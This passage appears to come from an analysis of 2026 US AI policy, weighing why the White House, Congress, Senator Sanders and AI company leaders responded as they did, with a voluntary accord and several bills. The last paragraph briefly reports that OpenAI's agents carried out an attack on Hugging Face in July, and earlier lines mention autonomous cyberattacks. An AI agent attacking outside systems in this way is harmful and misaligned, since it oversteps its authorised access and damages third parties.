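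Mythos explains the earlier change in the White House better than the incidents do, since it came three months before them. It is a weaker explanation for the bills, because the rush of legislation came in July and September.

LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic largely motivated the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune bill. That may overstate the resignation's role, because aides told Roll Call that the bill built on legislation Thune and Klobuchar had worked on in the previous Congress. The resignation seems to have made that work urgent. Gold found sources who called the bill the only viable AI safety legislation before 2027.

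Within days, leaders of some of the largest AI companies were also calling for a slower pace, and AI-related shares fell around the world. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters at the signing of the accord that the technology had "very real risks". These leaders were harder for Congress to ignore than a small nonprofit that had published a scenario, because they had a great deal to lose from a slowdown.

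Trump and the House leadership drew the opposite conclusion. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, thought the fear of human extinction was overstated and said companies that wanted to slow down should do so. He opposed a moratorium because America would "lose our edge to China". The same warnings that revived bills in Congress led the White House to invite the companies to regulate themselves. The bills are closer to Plan A than the accord is, but neither resembles it much.

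Public opinion probably affected the form of the accord more than its timing. The Associated Press described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, five weeks before an election and amid bipartisan opposition to datacenters. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to voters without accepting the regulation he had just attacked, while Sanders could respond to the same voters by demanding a ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his bill, as reported in Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

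Greenblatt, who is part of the authors' circle, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and members of Congress who cited the attack in September may have relied partly on his work. If so, he influenced them by establishing what OpenAI's agents had done in July, rather than through the scenario or any forecast about what AI would do by 2027.
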